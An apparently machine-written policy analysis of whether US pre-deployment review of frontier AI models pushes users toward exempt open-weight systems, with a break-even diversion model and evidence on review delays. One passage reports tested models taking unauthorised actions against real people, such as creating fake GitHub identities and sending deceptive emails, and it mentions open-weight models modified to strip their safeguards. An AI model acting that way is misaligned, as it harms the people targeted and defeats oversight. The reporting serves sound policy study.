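# Does pre-deployment review of frontier AI models push users toward exempt, less-evaluated systems?

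## What is reviewed before release and what is exempt

In pre-deployment review, a government, or testers it appoints, examines an AI model before the developer offers it to the public. Such review concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2026 the United States began to review some of them under a formally voluntary arrangement. Many other models reach users without review, chiefly those that anyone can download, but also weaker and foreign ones. Whether review pushes users towards these models depends first on which models a government reviews, and the US federal government, China, the European Union and the American states have made quite different choices.

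### Closed and open-weight models

A chatbot's model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text and other data. The developer of a closed model keeps those numbers private. Users send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner, and receive only the answers. After release, the developer can therefore still filter requests, keep logs, block accounts or withdraw the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their leading models this way.

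The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, "allowing others to download and customize the models" (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). TechCentral.ie (2026) lists Meta and Nvidia among the American developers of such models, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, and Mistral in France. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model privately, train it further, and remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. If a tester finds a fault in a closed model a month after launch, the developer can still repair it for every user, whereas a fault in an open-weight model must be repaired before publication for the repair to reach everyone.

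### What a test before release examines

Testers typically give the model tasks that would help an attacker, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing code to exploit it. They test how capable the model is without its safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules for preventing harmful use) and how hard those safeguards are to bypass. They also watch what the model does when it acts on its own over many steps. For evaluations in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave two models internet access and turned off key cyber-safety filters. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI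 rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

The new American review has a narrow focus on hacking ability. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, groups the risks of frontier models into deliberate misuse (chemical and biological attacks as well as cyberattacks), malfunctions such as loss of control, and harm from wide deployment across society. A model can go through a cyber review without anyone having checked it for most of these risks.

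The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does some wider testing, evaluating frontier models before release by agreement with their developers. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the new order into effect. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

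### The American framework

The current arrangement grew out of alarm over Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The White House then started work on an executive order. President Trump rejected a first draft on 21 May and signed a reduced version on 2 June, which gives the government up to 30 days with each model instead of the 90 in the draft. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, describes it as voluntary, like the review in the signed order. It is therefore unclear whether the signed order also made a mandatory review voluntary.

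*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The Director of the National Security Agency then decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer also jointly choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

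The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. Since public release usually comes later, the delay before it can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick observes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

Officials finished the detailed framework at the start of August and presented it on 4 August to a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The White House did not publish it, although Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies only the capability threshold, not the framework itself. Outsiders therefore rely on accounts from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to the fullest account, Axios' *Scoop*, a covered model is closed-source,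 has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but the last two conditions are not clearly defined. Officials encouraged companies to hand over versions close to launch. During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees can make only limited use of it. The framework does not cover open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after their developers have released them.

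Accounts differ on whether the exclusion covers all open models or only American ones. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, describes an exemption for open models "made by U.S. companies". Axios describes open models in general as excluded, as do Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The company blog SmarterX, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese open-weight models also appear to be exempt. The difference matters little for Chinese developers, who were never likely to join a voluntary American scheme. It could matter more for a company like Mistral, which is foreign but might well cooperate if asked.

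The exclusion may also be temporary. Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the August meeting they might add open-weight models later. A week afterwards, *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网科技 relaying WIRED, quoted a White House official who expected this within months, once open models match Anthropic's Mythos class and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Models that trail the leaders will eventually reach a fixed threshold like that one, but a developer that stays a few months behind may never meet a "state-of-the-art" threshold if that threshold rises with the best current model.

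Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change has happened. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models are covered among the unanswered questions.

Critics call all this de facto licensing, based more on events than on the order's wording. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licence, though no single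 one does. Critics well to its right agree. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that officials were concocting a "de facto licensing regime", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made the same charge in June.

On the other side, a contributor to the law and policy site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. Both descriptions seem partly right. No law obliges a developer to submit a model, but industry executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, and they had seen what happened to Anthropic. If the leading developers act as though they need approval, their customers wait just as they would under a formal licence.

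### What "exempt" can mean

An exempt system here is any model or product that users can adopt even though it has not passed the review in question. A written exclusion, such as the one for open models, is only one way a system can be exempt.

Models can also be exempt because they are less capable. Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit their models, and Axios heard that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be exempt. The government may never have examined such a model, even if it is closed, American and widely used.

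Foreign developers may be out of the framework's reach. It relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, and "China doesn't care about that." The article lists other tools that officials have considered for Chinese models, including trade blacklisting and an official advisory against their use, but these would restrict access to the models rather than test them.

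Review before release does not cover models already on the market, so every older model remains available as a substitute while a new one waits. A developer may also use a model internally without releasing it. Nolan notes that earlier governance proposals overlooked this internal use, which the August limits on employees' access seem to address, though only during the review window.

The American scheme is voluntary, so a developer can also fall outside it by declining to take part or by knowing too little to opt in. Semafor found that some firms that had not been briefed were worried about knowing too little.

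### China, the European Union and two American states

China requires generative AI services, rather than the underlying models, to be reviewed before release. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the service cannot launch until the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, registers it. The accompanying technical standard mostly covers content, including political material, discrimination and breaches of personal rights, and includes little about hacking ability. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer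 can therefore register its chatbot at home and publish weights that reach American users without a comparable review of what the model can do in a cyberattack.

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models but does not require official approval before release. Providers must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models released under a free and open-source licence, with their weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties. They lose this exemption if they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must notify the European Commission, conduct their own evaluations and adversarial testing,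 reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and impose fines. The Act also applies to foreign providers that place models on the EU market. Providers of models already on that market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California and New York require frontier developers to publish and report safety information, but a developer that complies can release a model when it chooses, without a government test. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with more requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the time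 they deploy it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not exempt open-weight models. It also covers some internal use, because large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they run in-house. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

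### The question

Of these regimes, only the American and Chinese ones include a government examination of the finished product before it reaches users, and only the American one specifically targets the most capable models. If review delays the newest closed model by some weeks, a hospital, software company or criminal that wants it may wait, keep using its current model, or move to one that has not been through the review, such as an open-weight model from China or the United States. Review could also draw users away from exempt models if official approval makes customers more comfortable with reviewed ones, as some makers of open models fear. The question is how many users move to exempt systems because of the review, and whether their moving does more harm than the review prevents.

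## What displacement is and when it raises total risk

Pre-deployment review can push some users to exempt systems and still lower total risk. Whether it does depends on how many users move, how dangerous their new system is, and how much safer the review makes the model for those who stay. Displacement should count only users who move because of the review, since people change AI models for many other reasons.

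### What counts as displacement

Displacement is use that would have gone to the reviewed model but moves to an exempt system because of the review. For example, a software company might plan to search its code for security flaws with a new closed model, but use an exempt open-weight model instead because a review holds the closed one back for six weeks. The diversion share, d, is the displaced fraction of the use that the reviewed model would have had without review. Because d measures use rather than users, a company that sends a third of its work to an exempt model and the rest to the reviewed one adds only that third to the displaced use.

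Companies may also move because they fear losing access later. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* describes how the American restrictions of June 2026 disrupted startups that had built the newest models into their products. Anthropic's models were taken off the market by export controls, not by a review. But a startup that adopts an open model because it expects reviews to cause similar interruptions has also been displaced, even if each review turns out to be quick.

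Download counts and market shares cannot separate displacement from ordinary price competition. American companies increasingly use Chinese open models because they are cheaper and about as good as domestic ones, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). A company that switches for this reason would have switched without review, so its use does not count towards d. It would count if the cost of review had raised the closed model's price and that increase had caused the switch.

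Many users of a delayed model go back to an older one. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked 297 developers who lost Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days in June. During the suspension, about three quarters of the code changes they submitted with Claude's help were credited to Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model. Going back to an older reviewed model is not displacement, because testers have examined that model. Opus 4.8 is a borderline case because it was on the market before officials finished the American framework, so on a strict reading it is exempt. But Anthropic can still monitor and withdraw it, unlike a downloaded model, so the calculation below treats users who fall back to an older model as a separate group.

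Some users do without AI for a while. A charity that planned to check its website for security flaws with the new model might leave the site unchecked until the model arrives. Any flaws would go unfixed for longer, and the harm could be serious if an attacker found one first, but the charity has not moved to an exempt system.

Developers relocating is different from users switching models. A laboratory might move its research from California to Singapore to escape limits on internal use during review, but still submit its models for review so it can sell them to Americans. Its customers would keep using reviewed models, so d would not change. Economists make the same distinction in studies of carbon regulation. Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, mainly models output shifting to unregulated firms and discusses factory relocation as an extension. Relocation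 leads to displacement only if the laboratory then offers a model without review and users choose it because a reviewed one is late.

Approval might also make people careless. If a hospital learns that the government has tested a model, it might stop checking the model's summaries of patient records. The hospital still uses the reviewed model, so d stays the same, but each use causes more harm and the review prevents less harm than its designers expected.

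### The argument in four premises

The argument that displacement makes review counterproductive needs four premises:

1. Review adds delay or friction to the use of reviewed models.
2. Some users respond by moving to exempt systems.
3. Exempt systems do more harm per use than reviewed ones.
4. The harm this adds exceeds the harm that review prevents.

Each premise can be true even if the next one is false. For example, a review might delay a model by a month without the developer losing any users, if an older model is good enough for all of them.

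Several commentators expected users to move after the June restrictions. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some applications. But Leicht also thought that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues more generally that if governments restrict access without providing a supervised alternative, demand moves to informal tools and foreign providers, where oversight is minimal. The paper is mainly about restrictions on open models, not delays to closed ones. Its evidence includes a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited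 public AI tools. People clearly work around bans, but those tools may well have included the leading closed chatbots, so the survey is weak evidence that users move to exempt systems.

The third premise has an obvious basis, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards. But a weaker model may do less harm even without safeguards, so it matters a good deal how much weaker the exempt models are. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites an open letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind" the best American ones.

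The argument is strongest when this capability lag is short, because the lag affects both the second and third premises. An exempt model that nearly matches the reviewed one will attract more users and be more useful to an attacker.

Even so, the first three premises establish only that displacement has a downside. Whether that downside outweighs the benefit of review depends on the size of each.

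### The break-even diversion

Let h0 be the average harm per use of the new model if its developer releases it without review, h1 the harm per use after review, and he the harm per use of the exempt systems. Suppose for now that all would-be use goes either to the reviewed model or to an exempt system, and that the total amount of use does not change. Without review, the average harm per use is h0. With review, a share 1 − d of the use causes harm h1 and a share d causes harm he, so the average is:

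(1 − d) × h1 + d × he = h1 + d × (he − h1)

Review lowers risk when this average is below h0. Subtracting h1 from both sides, and dividing by he − h1 (which is positive if the third premise holds), gives:

d < (h0 − h1) / (he − h1)

The right-hand side is the break-even diversion. If h0 = 10, h1 = 4 and he = 16, in arbitrary units, the break-even is 6/12, or 0.5, so review lowers risk as long as less than half of the would-be use moves to exempt systems. Average harm falls from 10 to 5.2 if 10% moves, but rises to 12.4 if 70% moves. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real model's harm.

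Changing one number at a time shows what the break-even depends on:

| Illustrative case | h0 | h1 | he | Break-even diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 4 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Review removes little harm | 10 | 9 | 16 | 0.14 |
| Exempt systems are far more harmful | 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.17 |
| Exempt systems match the unreviewed model | 10 | 4 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Exempt systems are less harmful than the unreviewed model | 10 | 4 | 8 | None: review always lowers risk |

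The last two rows show a limit on the argument. If he is no greater than h0, no amount of diversion can reverse the gain from review, because even users who leave end up with a system no more harmful than the one they would have had without review. The third premise is therefore too weak, because it compares exempt systems with the reviewed model. For diversion to raise total risk, exempt systems must do more harm per use than the new frontier model would have done without review. An open model that is some months behind but has no working safeguards might meet that condition for some kinds of harm but not others.

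Review can also lower he, because attackers who use exempt models cannot exploit flaws that the American scheme's trusted partners repair during their early access. If these repairs lowered he from 16 to 13 in the starting case, the break-even would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67.

These values are all averages, so they apply only if the users who move are typical. If attackers move more readily than hospitals, each group needs its own values. Commey (2026) builds this point into a model of release decisions in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

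### A break-even from air travel

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used this kind of reasoning in 2005, when it dropped the idea of requiring safety seats for children under two, who may fly on a parent's lap without a ticket. The requirement would have meant buying another ticket, and the FAA expected some families to drive instead, which is more dangerous. The acting chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board objected that the decision left children at unnecessary risk, according to AviationPros' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005).

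The families could pay for the seat, cancel the trip or drive, options that resemble those of people waiting for a model. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) assumes that about 14% of affected families would drive, adding 6.4 billion vehicle miles over ten years. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, the extra driving would cause 72 more road deaths, against perhaps one infant saved in the air. On those figures, total deaths would rise if more than about 0.2% of affected families drove instead of flying.

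An earlier study by Thomas Newman and two colleagues put the break-even at 5 to 10%, according to the University of Washington's *Proposal to require child restraint seats in airlines could cause more deaths* (2003). Much of the gap comes from which deaths each analysis counted and how many it expected the seats to prevent. Newman's team expected the seats to prevent four deaths in a decade and compared these with road deaths among young children alone. The FAA expected them to prevent at most one in a decade and counted road deaths among everyone in the car, plus cyclists and pedestrians. The two break-evens differ by a factor of at least 25, even though both rest on good records of deaths in the air and on the road. Harm per use of an AI model is much harder to measure.

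### Older models and diversion that lasts

The simple formula leaves out users who fall back to an older model. If they account for a share r of the would-be use, and the older model causes harm hr per use, the average harm under review becomes:

(1 − d − r) × h1 + d × he + r × hr

Setting this below h0 and solving for d gives a new condition:

d < (h0 − h1 − r × (hr − h1)) / (he − h1)

If 30% of use falls back to an older model with hr = 6 and the other illustrative values stay the same, the break-even drops from 0.5 to 0.45. If the older model is weak enough that hr is only 3, the break-even rises to 0.525 instead. Both changes are small, and fallback probably matters more because it reduces d. Someone who can manage with an older model for a month has little reason to look for an exempt one. The same formula covers users who do without AI if hr = 0, but it leaves out the benefits they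 lose, such as finding a security flaw before an attacker does.

The diversion share, d, also depends on how long users stay away. Suppose a model would have a useful life of 12 months, but review takes up the first month, during which 40% of its would-be use goes to exempt systems. If all of that use returns on release, d for the year is 0.4/12, or about 3%. But if a quarter of it never returns, exempt systems keep 10% of the would-be use for the other 11 months, and d rises to 12.5%. Nearly three quarters of the diversion then happens after review ends.

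A brief delay can therefore do lasting damage if it leads users to rebuild their software around an exempt model or sign a contract for one. Users do not always return to a model when access is restored. Fable 5 accounted for 82% of the Claude-assisted submissions from Hua's developers before the suspension and 27% in the two weeks after access returned. Those figures cover only Claude models, so they are evidence that use of Fable 5 did not fully recover, but not that developers moved to exempt systems.

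### Partial regulation in economics

Environmental economists have long studied a similar problem, because pollution rules often cover only some of the plants that pollute. Fowlie (2009), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, simulated carbon regulation of California's electricity sector that exempted producers in other states. In the paper's Cournot model, each firm chooses how much to produce given what the others produce, and total output determines the price. Regulation raises the regulated firms' costs, so they produce less and emit less. The price of electricity rises, the exempt firms produce more, and their extra emissions cancel part of the regulated firms' reduction, an effect economists call leakage.

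Fowlie assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and that firms differ in how much they emit per unit of electricity. Ritz points out that regulated firms in the model cannot switch to cleaner production, so they can reduce emissions only by producing less. In the simulation, regulation that exempted out-of-state producers reduced emissions by about a third as much as complete regulation would have, at more than twice the cost per ton. Total emissions can rise in the model only if the exempt firms are sufficiently dirtier than the regulated ones.

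Ritz allows regulated firms to become cleaner, which brings the model closer to AI review. Ritz defines the leakage rate as the increase in emissions from exempt firms divided by the reduction from regulated firms. Total emissions rise when the rate is above 1. The same ratio for AI review is:

leakage = (d × he) / (h0 − (1 − d) × h1)

Setting the leakage ratio equal to 1 and solving for d gives the break-even diversion derived above. Below that point, the ratio measures how much of the benefit displacement destroys. In the illustrative case, diverting a quarter of use produces leakage of 4/7, or 57%. Average harm falls from 10 to 7, rather than to 4 as it would without diversion. Diversion at half the break-even level therefore halves the net benefit of review, so a regime that stays below the break-even may still be a poor one.

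Most differences between AI review and carbon regulation suggest that review would cause less leakage. Fowlie's regulated firms cut emissions only by selling less, whereas the main purpose of review is to make the product safer. In Ritz's estimates for European steel, leakage is around 75% if regulated plants do not become any cleaner and can be much lower if they do. Ritz also finds that leakage can be much lower when products are strongly differentiated. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, but AI models differ in quality and in how well they fit a customer's software. A carbon price also adds to the cost of every unit, whereas review mainly delays the start of sales. One difference suggests more leakage, which is that anyone with enough hardware can copy an open-weight model, while an exempt power company may need to build a new plant to expand.

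### When regulation makes developers relax

Safety regulation can also backfire without any user changing models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a regulator, a generalist company that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies, and the companies agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist then invests in safety, and the specialist can raise the level further. Each company maximises its own profit. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final safety level, and each company's cost grows with the square of its contribution to safety.

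Their main theorem is that, whenever the two companies share the revenue, some minimum safety level imposed on the specialist alone will make the final product less safe than no regulation would. The minimum has to be below the level the companies would have reached anyway. The generalist knows that the specialist must meet the minimum to sell anything, so it cuts its own spending on safety and leaves the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist then does just enough to comply.

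In their worked example, with all cost and revenue factors set to 1, the unregulated product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Imposing a minimum of 0.49 on the specialist lowers that level to 0.49. Their equations also allow larger losses. If the companies split the revenue equally, a minimum of 0.38 leads the generalist to cut its investment from 0.25 to zero, and the final safety level drops from 0.5 to 0.38.

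Setting minimums for both companies can have the opposite effect. With a minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, the product becomes safer and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each company is willing to invest more if it can rely on the other to do the same, and the rules require both to do so.

The theorem fits pre-deployment review only loosely. It doesn't model users choosing between products or an exempt competitor, so it cannot show whether displacement occurs. Review of frontier models also applies to the generalist, while the backfiring in the theorem comes from regulating the specialist alone. In one of the numerical examples by Laufer and colleagues, a minimum for the generalist alone made the products slightly safer in all three uses they modelled. The theorem is more useful as a warning about h1. A developer that expects a specialist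 or government tester to catch its mistakes may do less testing of its own, and review will then remove less harm than the break-even calculation assumes.

Developers could also respond by changing what they release. The break-even formula takes the supply of exempt systems as given, but as long as open models remain exempt, a company could avoid review by publishing its model's weights. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a choice that developers make partly in response to penalties and thresholds. If review led developers to open models they would otherwise have kept closed, users would have better exempt systems to move to, and both d and h_e could rise.

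## How long review holds a model back

Review delays models in the United States, as the first premise says, but the known delays are short. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its restricted launch, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. Most users can also keep using the developer's previous model while they wait. A short delay is more likely to drive them away if they cannot tell when it will end, or if they fear losing the new model after building on it.

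### Four kinds of friction

A fixed wait is the easiest for users to plan around. If a bank's security team knows that a model will arrive in 30 days, it can weigh another month with its current tool against the effort of setting up a different one. Few teams would rebuild their software to avoid a one-month wait unless the work was urgent.

An open-ended wait makes that comparison impossible. The team might turn down an exempt model in the first week because it expects the new one in the second, and then face the same choice a week later. The longer it has waited, the less it may trust any promised date. Users faced this uncertainty in June 2026, when the American framework did not yet exist. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) described opaque rules that officials were apparently inventing "on the fly". Even the 30-day limit in the June order does not make the wait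 fully predictable. As the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out, testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is, and repairs take time to roll out.

When a model launches with restricted access, a company left out may have to compete with a rival that already has the better tool, so waiting hurts it more than if everyone had to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose their own early users, often including large business customers. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who said that by mid-July the administration had begun to dictate which organisations got access, although a White House official denied that it approves releases. If officials favour large American organisations, smaller and foreign users will have the most reason to look elsewhere.

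The fear of losing access affects even people who already have the model. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, it gave the company roughly 90 minutes' notice, according to Quartz (2026). An older closed model offers limited protection against such an order, since its developer could be forced to withdraw it too, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected partly that the order came after deployment, when customers already relied on the model. If a review before deployment found the problems that lead to such orders, users might be less afraid of losing access.

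### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the government asked it to limit the launch. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick warned Altman against a public release without that approval. The request to limit the launch came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Axios' source attributed it to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company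 to restrict a model before its release.

On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. They could use it through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but not in ChatGPT. The limits covered all three versions of the model: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Altman told staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release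 but did not expect such severe limits. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it should not become the default.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Mitchell reported that the administration had given the company permission to go ahead. The White House disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI widened the preview globally that night, according to 9to5Mac, and released all three versions to the public on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after its exchanges with the government.

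If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the restriction delayed public access by 13 days. Altman had told staff that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later", and the press reported this before the preview began. The wait was open-ended in principle, but anyone who had read those reports could treat it as lasting about two weeks, which turned out to be right.

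No usage figures show whether OpenAI lost users in those two weeks. Anecdotes suggest people were keen to get the model and willing to wait. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote of losing access to GPT-5.6 and starting "to go insane without it". Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) described users hyping the model over the weekend before release. But these were enthusiasts, and a company that had quietly moved to a Chinese model would have had little reason to announce it. Analysts at RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warned that the American restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory, but they were forecasting effects on innovation and foreign sales and did not measure how many users left.

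Any users who did leave had several closed models to choose from. *The Once and Future Fable 5* notes that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 while people were still waiting for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Fable 5 then returned about a week before GPT-5.6 became public. A customer who left OpenAI for Fable 5 would hardly be an example of displacement, since Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards to that model before the government lifted its restrictions.

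### Review times before and since August

Nobody outside the process can say how long models released since August spent in review. In early November the administration declined to produce key documents about its AI testing framework, despite an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

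The launch of OpenAI's next flagship shows how hard it is to infer review time from outside. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that it would release the model first to a limited set of organisations and to paying users "over the coming days". Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that the model came out on 3 September, about a month after it was paused for triggering safety protocols. If a developer would have paused anyway, review accounts only for the time it adds to the pause.

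After Astra, OpenAI published safety documentation for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Including Astra's, that makes four sets of documents in 75 days. If every model had a 30-day review, some reviews must have overlapped. Otherwise, the reviews may have been shorter, or some models may have fallen outside the framework. In any of these cases, review has not stopped OpenAI from releasing models every few weeks.

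Outside testing from before the framework existed is better documented. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected test durations from developers' and testers' reports, using Claude for the research and spot-checking the results. Many developers disclosed no durations, so the list may not be representative.

| Model | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
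| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR, an independent evaluator | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks, with access from 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

Most of these tests took much less than 30 days, but short tests can leave gaps. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks. By that standard, the American 30-day limit is not excessive.

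A review delays the release only if it takes longer than the developer's own remaining preparations. If a developer needs three more weeks to finish its product when it hands over the model, and the review takes four, users wait one extra week. The American framework reduces the overlap between review and preparation by encouraging companies to submit versions close to launch.

Reliable waiting times for China's registration are hard to find. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) emphasises that China already has a way to hold models back, but displacement depends on how long it holds them. A long wait could push Chinese users towards unregistered tools. It would do less to slow the supply of exempt models abroad, because registration does not cover the publication of weights.

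### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching an open-weight model to the closed model it performs most like and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

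In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak cryptography. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that normally take an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

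The second test used "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. The one that AISI describes in most detail has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability. The headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 well but understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags on long attacks.

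AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. They also lack active defenders, so they do not show how either model would fare against a well-protected company. The estimate may slightly exaggerate the lag, since the testers did not try to maximize the open models' performance.

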